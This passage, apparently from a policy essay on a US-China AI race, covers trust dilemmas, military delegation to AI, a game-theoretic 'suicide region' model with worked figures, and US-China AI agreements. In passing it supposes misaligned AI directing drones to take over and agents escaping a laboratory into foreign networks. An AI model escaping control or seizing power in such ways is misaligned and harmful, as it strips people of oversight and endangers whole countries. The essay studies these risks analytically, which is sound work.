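A state that gains a military advantage from AI does not necessarily risk losing control of it. A hydrogen bomb can destroy an enemy's capital but has no aims of its own. AI could also give one side a decisive advantage through many separate improvements in radar, codebreaking and drone design, none of which could take over anything. A government that expects this kind of AI can consistently race to build it while wanting to keep AI under control.

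The argument is also weaker if a lead in AI would be useful but not decisive. States would still gain by moving fast, but rivals would be less likely to go to war over the lead. And even if Katzke and Futerman are right that states face a trust dilemma, each state needs some reason to believe that the others are holding back.

### Fear, secrecy and military delegation

States have good reason to distrust one another's promises. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and then ran a huge secret biological weapons programme. Agreements have worked better where states could check them from a distance. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but left out underground tests because they could not agree on inspections. Satellites can detect the enormous data centres that companies use to train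 leading AI models, but not what the chips inside are computing.

Secrecy would also remove checks that now apply to companies. In 2026, outside researchers worked inside both OpenAI and Anthropic and published some of what they found. A secret military project would probably not admit anyone who could publish findings, and an employee who warned the public about it might go to prison.

Some officials openly accept more risk for the sake of speed. Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, ordered the armed forces to adopt AI quickly. He said that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", as quoted in *The AI Race Isn't Real* by the law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026).

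War gives armies a strong reason to delegate decisions to AI. If an AI system can choose a target in 10 seconds and an officer needs another 50 to check it, an army that skips the check can fire six times as often. Arbel and Tokson point out that both sides in the war in Ukraine use drones that can find and destroy targets without explicit human permission. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, says in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that China's army wants to use AI to act faster than its enemies. He warns that without clear limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on machines' recommendations.

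The washing-machine company could not take back control without losing its market, and an army that took back control might lose a war. The decisions an army hands over also involve weapons. A misaligned system that already directed thousands of drones would need to acquire much less to take over than one that managed a factory.

### Two powers racing to deploy

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* examines how far the fear of coming second could push two states. Whichever deploys artificial general intelligence first pays a cost I. With probability π, the AI is safe and worth V. Otherwise, a disaster costs each state D. Safety research raises π over time, though each extra year helps less. If the loser gets a share S of the AI's value, the payoffs are:

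- for the state that deploys first, (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I;
- for the other state, SπV − (1 − π)D.

The paper expects S to be close to zero, because it assumes that the winner would dominate the loser militarily and economically. When a state compares going first with going second, the cost of disaster, (1 − π)D, appears in both payoffs and cancels out. With S at zero, going first is therefore better whenever

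V > I/π.

But deploying brings an expected gain, compared with nobody deploying, only if

V > (I + (1 − π)D)/π.

The paper calls the range between these two values the suicide region. In that range, a state deploys AI even though it expects a loss, because it expects to lose more if its rival deploys first.

Suppose the AI costs $0.4 trillion and is 80% likely to be safe, and a disaster would cost each state $10 trillion. The suicide region then runs from $0.5 trillion to $3 trillion. The table shows the expected results, in trillions of dollars, for an AI worth $2 trillion.

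| Cost of disaster to each state | State that goes first | Other state | Each state if nobody deploys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −0.8 | −2 | 0 |
| 20 | −2.8 | −4 | 0 |

In both rows, a state is $1.2 trillion better off going first than second, so doubling the cost of a disaster does not make it less eager to beat its rival. It does extend the suicide region, to $5.5 trillion. The paper contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, in which a state that does not strike first can expect to survive, so a more destructive war gives it more reason to wait.

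As with the firms in the stag hunt, the cost cancels out only if each state is certain that the other will deploy. With these payoffs, an unsure state should deploy first only if the chance that its rival would otherwise deploy is above 40% for a disaster costing $10 trillion, or above 70% for one costing $20 trillion.

The paper studies a race already under way, so it assumes the rival will hurry. It contrasts its result with a 2025 RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which two states decide beforehand whether to race. In that model, mutual restraint becomes stable once the harm from misalignment exceeds the advantage of going first.

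A state may also hurry because it thinks its rival is careless. Suppose each state believes that its own AI is 80% likely to be safe and its rival's only 60%, though at least one of them must be wrong. Waiting now has an expected cost of $4 trillion instead of $2 trillion, while going first still costs $0.8 trillion. Each would go first to stop the other, even if its own AI were worth nothing. Doubling the cost of a disaster gives each more reason to hurry, because it raises the advantage of going first from $3.2 trillion to $5.2 trillion.

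The model assumes that a disaster costs both states the same. Suppose it would cost the state that caused it $10 trillion but the other state only $4 trillion, perhaps because the damage began in the first state's own networks. With equally safe AI worth $2 trillion, going first and going second would both have an expected cost of $0.8 trillion, so neither state would have a reason to hurry. Governments therefore have a selfish reason to prevent accidents that would mostly harm their own countries. A takeover would also harm other countries, so the assumption of equal costs fits it better.

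The paper suggests making a state forfeit a large deposit if it deploys an uncertified AI, or having the winner share the prize with the loser. In the example, the winner would have to give up about 45% of the AI's value to close the suicide region. It is hard to see who could make a state with a dominant AI keep a promise to share.

Monitoring could help early in the race, because a state that knew its rival was years behind could take more care. Near the end, a state that saw its rival about to deploy might rush out an unsafe system first. Deterrence by sabotage needs the same monitoring, so it carries the same risk of a rushed deployment.

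### Whether there is a race at all

Arbel and Tokson think the usual picture of an AI race with China is wrong because the competition has no finish line comparable to the Moon landing in the space race, and a lead lasts only until the other side catches up. They argue that a state could win for good only by using its lead to conquer its rival, destroy the rival's ability to do AI research, or threaten it into permanent submission.

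They also argue that knowledge leaks too fast for a lead to last. Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. OpenAI kept the methods behind o1, its first reasoning model, largely secret. But competitors learned from the model's release in September 2024 that the approach worked, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released its own reasoning model four months later. Anthropic has reported that three Chinese companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models so they could train their own on the answers.

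If Arbel and Tokson are right, S in the preemption model, the part of the AI's value that the loser keeps, is well above zero. If the loser kept 40%, going first would be better only if the AI was worth more than $2.5 trillion, up from $0.5 trillion. Neither state would then rush to deploy the $2 trillion AI in the example.

However, some leads last. Arbel and Tokson acknowledge that stealth aircraft and the machines that print the most advanced chips have given their makers an advantage for decades, because they depend on industrial skills that are hard to copy. They accept that an AI able to improve itself could extend a lead, though they expect shortages of hardware and electricity to slow that improvement. A company that kept its best model for internal use would leak less than one that sold access to it. Leaks make it harder for a careful leader to use its lead to work on safety, since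 its rivals soon catch up.

A contest can make both sides careless even if it has no finish line, and governments act on what they believe. Arbel and Tokson worry that talk of a race could create one, because each side's investment looks like a threat to the other. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh gave a similar warning in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018). In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh argues that American companies and officials had described a race with China to superintelligence without good evidence that China's government was taking part. In his view, China was more interested in using AI throughout its economy.

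One reply is that the Chinese government could hide such a project or start one later, and that DeepSeek has openly made artificial general intelligence its goal. Recent comments by Chinese experts fit neither view fully. DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı* reports on a forum in Hong Kong held after Amodei and Altman called for more caution on 30 November. Gao Wen, a member of a national committee that advises on AI, said development mattered more than anything else, but he favoured restrictions on systems that could exceed their design limits or change their own goals. Gong Ke, who heads a research institute on AI strategy, wanted safety standards and compulsory incident reports like those in aviation. Their position sounds more like a refusal to wait than an attempt to dominate the world, though they advise the government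 and do not speak for it.

A state can also race when no rival is close. By the end of 1944, American investigators had learned that Germany was nowhere near an atomic bomb. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project, but the project continued. If the United States hurries because it wrongly believes that China is about to build superintelligence, the system it builds will be just as dangerous as if the belief were true.

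### What the United States and China have agreed

Trump opposes any international limit on AI. At a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November, he rejected "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). He calls AI "super intelligence", or SI, and described it as "almost completely good", but said it has some bad elements that need careful management. The White House Accord is voluntary, which fits this position.

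Xi has called for more cooperation and urged countries to use open-source AI. Both leaders' positions suit their interests, since the country that claims to be ahead rejects limits and its challenger wants the technology shared.

The United States and China agreed in September to hold a dialogue about AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. In statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House promised another exchange "by November 2026", and China's State Council promised one "in November 2026".

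The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng led the first session of the US-China AI dialogue in September, and the two sides set the next one for 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. It is unclear whether that session took place. On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to share their best methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Gilad Abiri's opinion piece for the Chinese business outlet Caixin, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), proposes that they next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system.

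A channel for governments to warn each other about AI incidents could make a failed response less likely. If agents escaped from an American laboratory into Chinese networks, a quick warning might help China shut them out and keep it from mistaking the intrusion for an attack. Better tests could reduce the chance that a misaligned system is deployed, but neither measure would stop a government from hurrying.

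Bessent also said that Trump and Xi had agreed in Shenzhen that people should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI. VOA reports that no written statement from the talks includes this agreement. China's foreign ministry mentioned human control of AI but no specific limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. The American government has not said whether an officer would have to approve each strike or could approve a whole operation at once. If one approval covered thousands of strikes, people would formally remain involved while machines made most of the decisions.

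Meanwhile, the United States and China continue to compete. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese organizations rent in overseas data centres, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Bessent said that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

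Chip restrictions could make the race safer by widening the gap between the United States and China, if American companies used the extra time for safety. In the 2013 model by Armstrong and colleagues, a leader can take more precautions when its rivals know they are far behind. But restrictions may also convince China that the United States wants to subdue it, and encourage it to make its own chips. Bessent said China had ordered few of the Nvidia chips it could still buy under licence because it was trying to make its own.

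Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's top policy official, said in December that the United States was not "pursuing the strangulation of China", according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). Such reassurance could reduce the danger even without a rule about AI. In the example at the start of this section, if a government expected defeat to cost its country $10 trillion instead of $100 trillion, the highest risk of disaster it would accept would fall from 29% to about 3%. But Colby also insisted on a balance of power in America's favour, and China has no guarantee that the next administration will agree with him.
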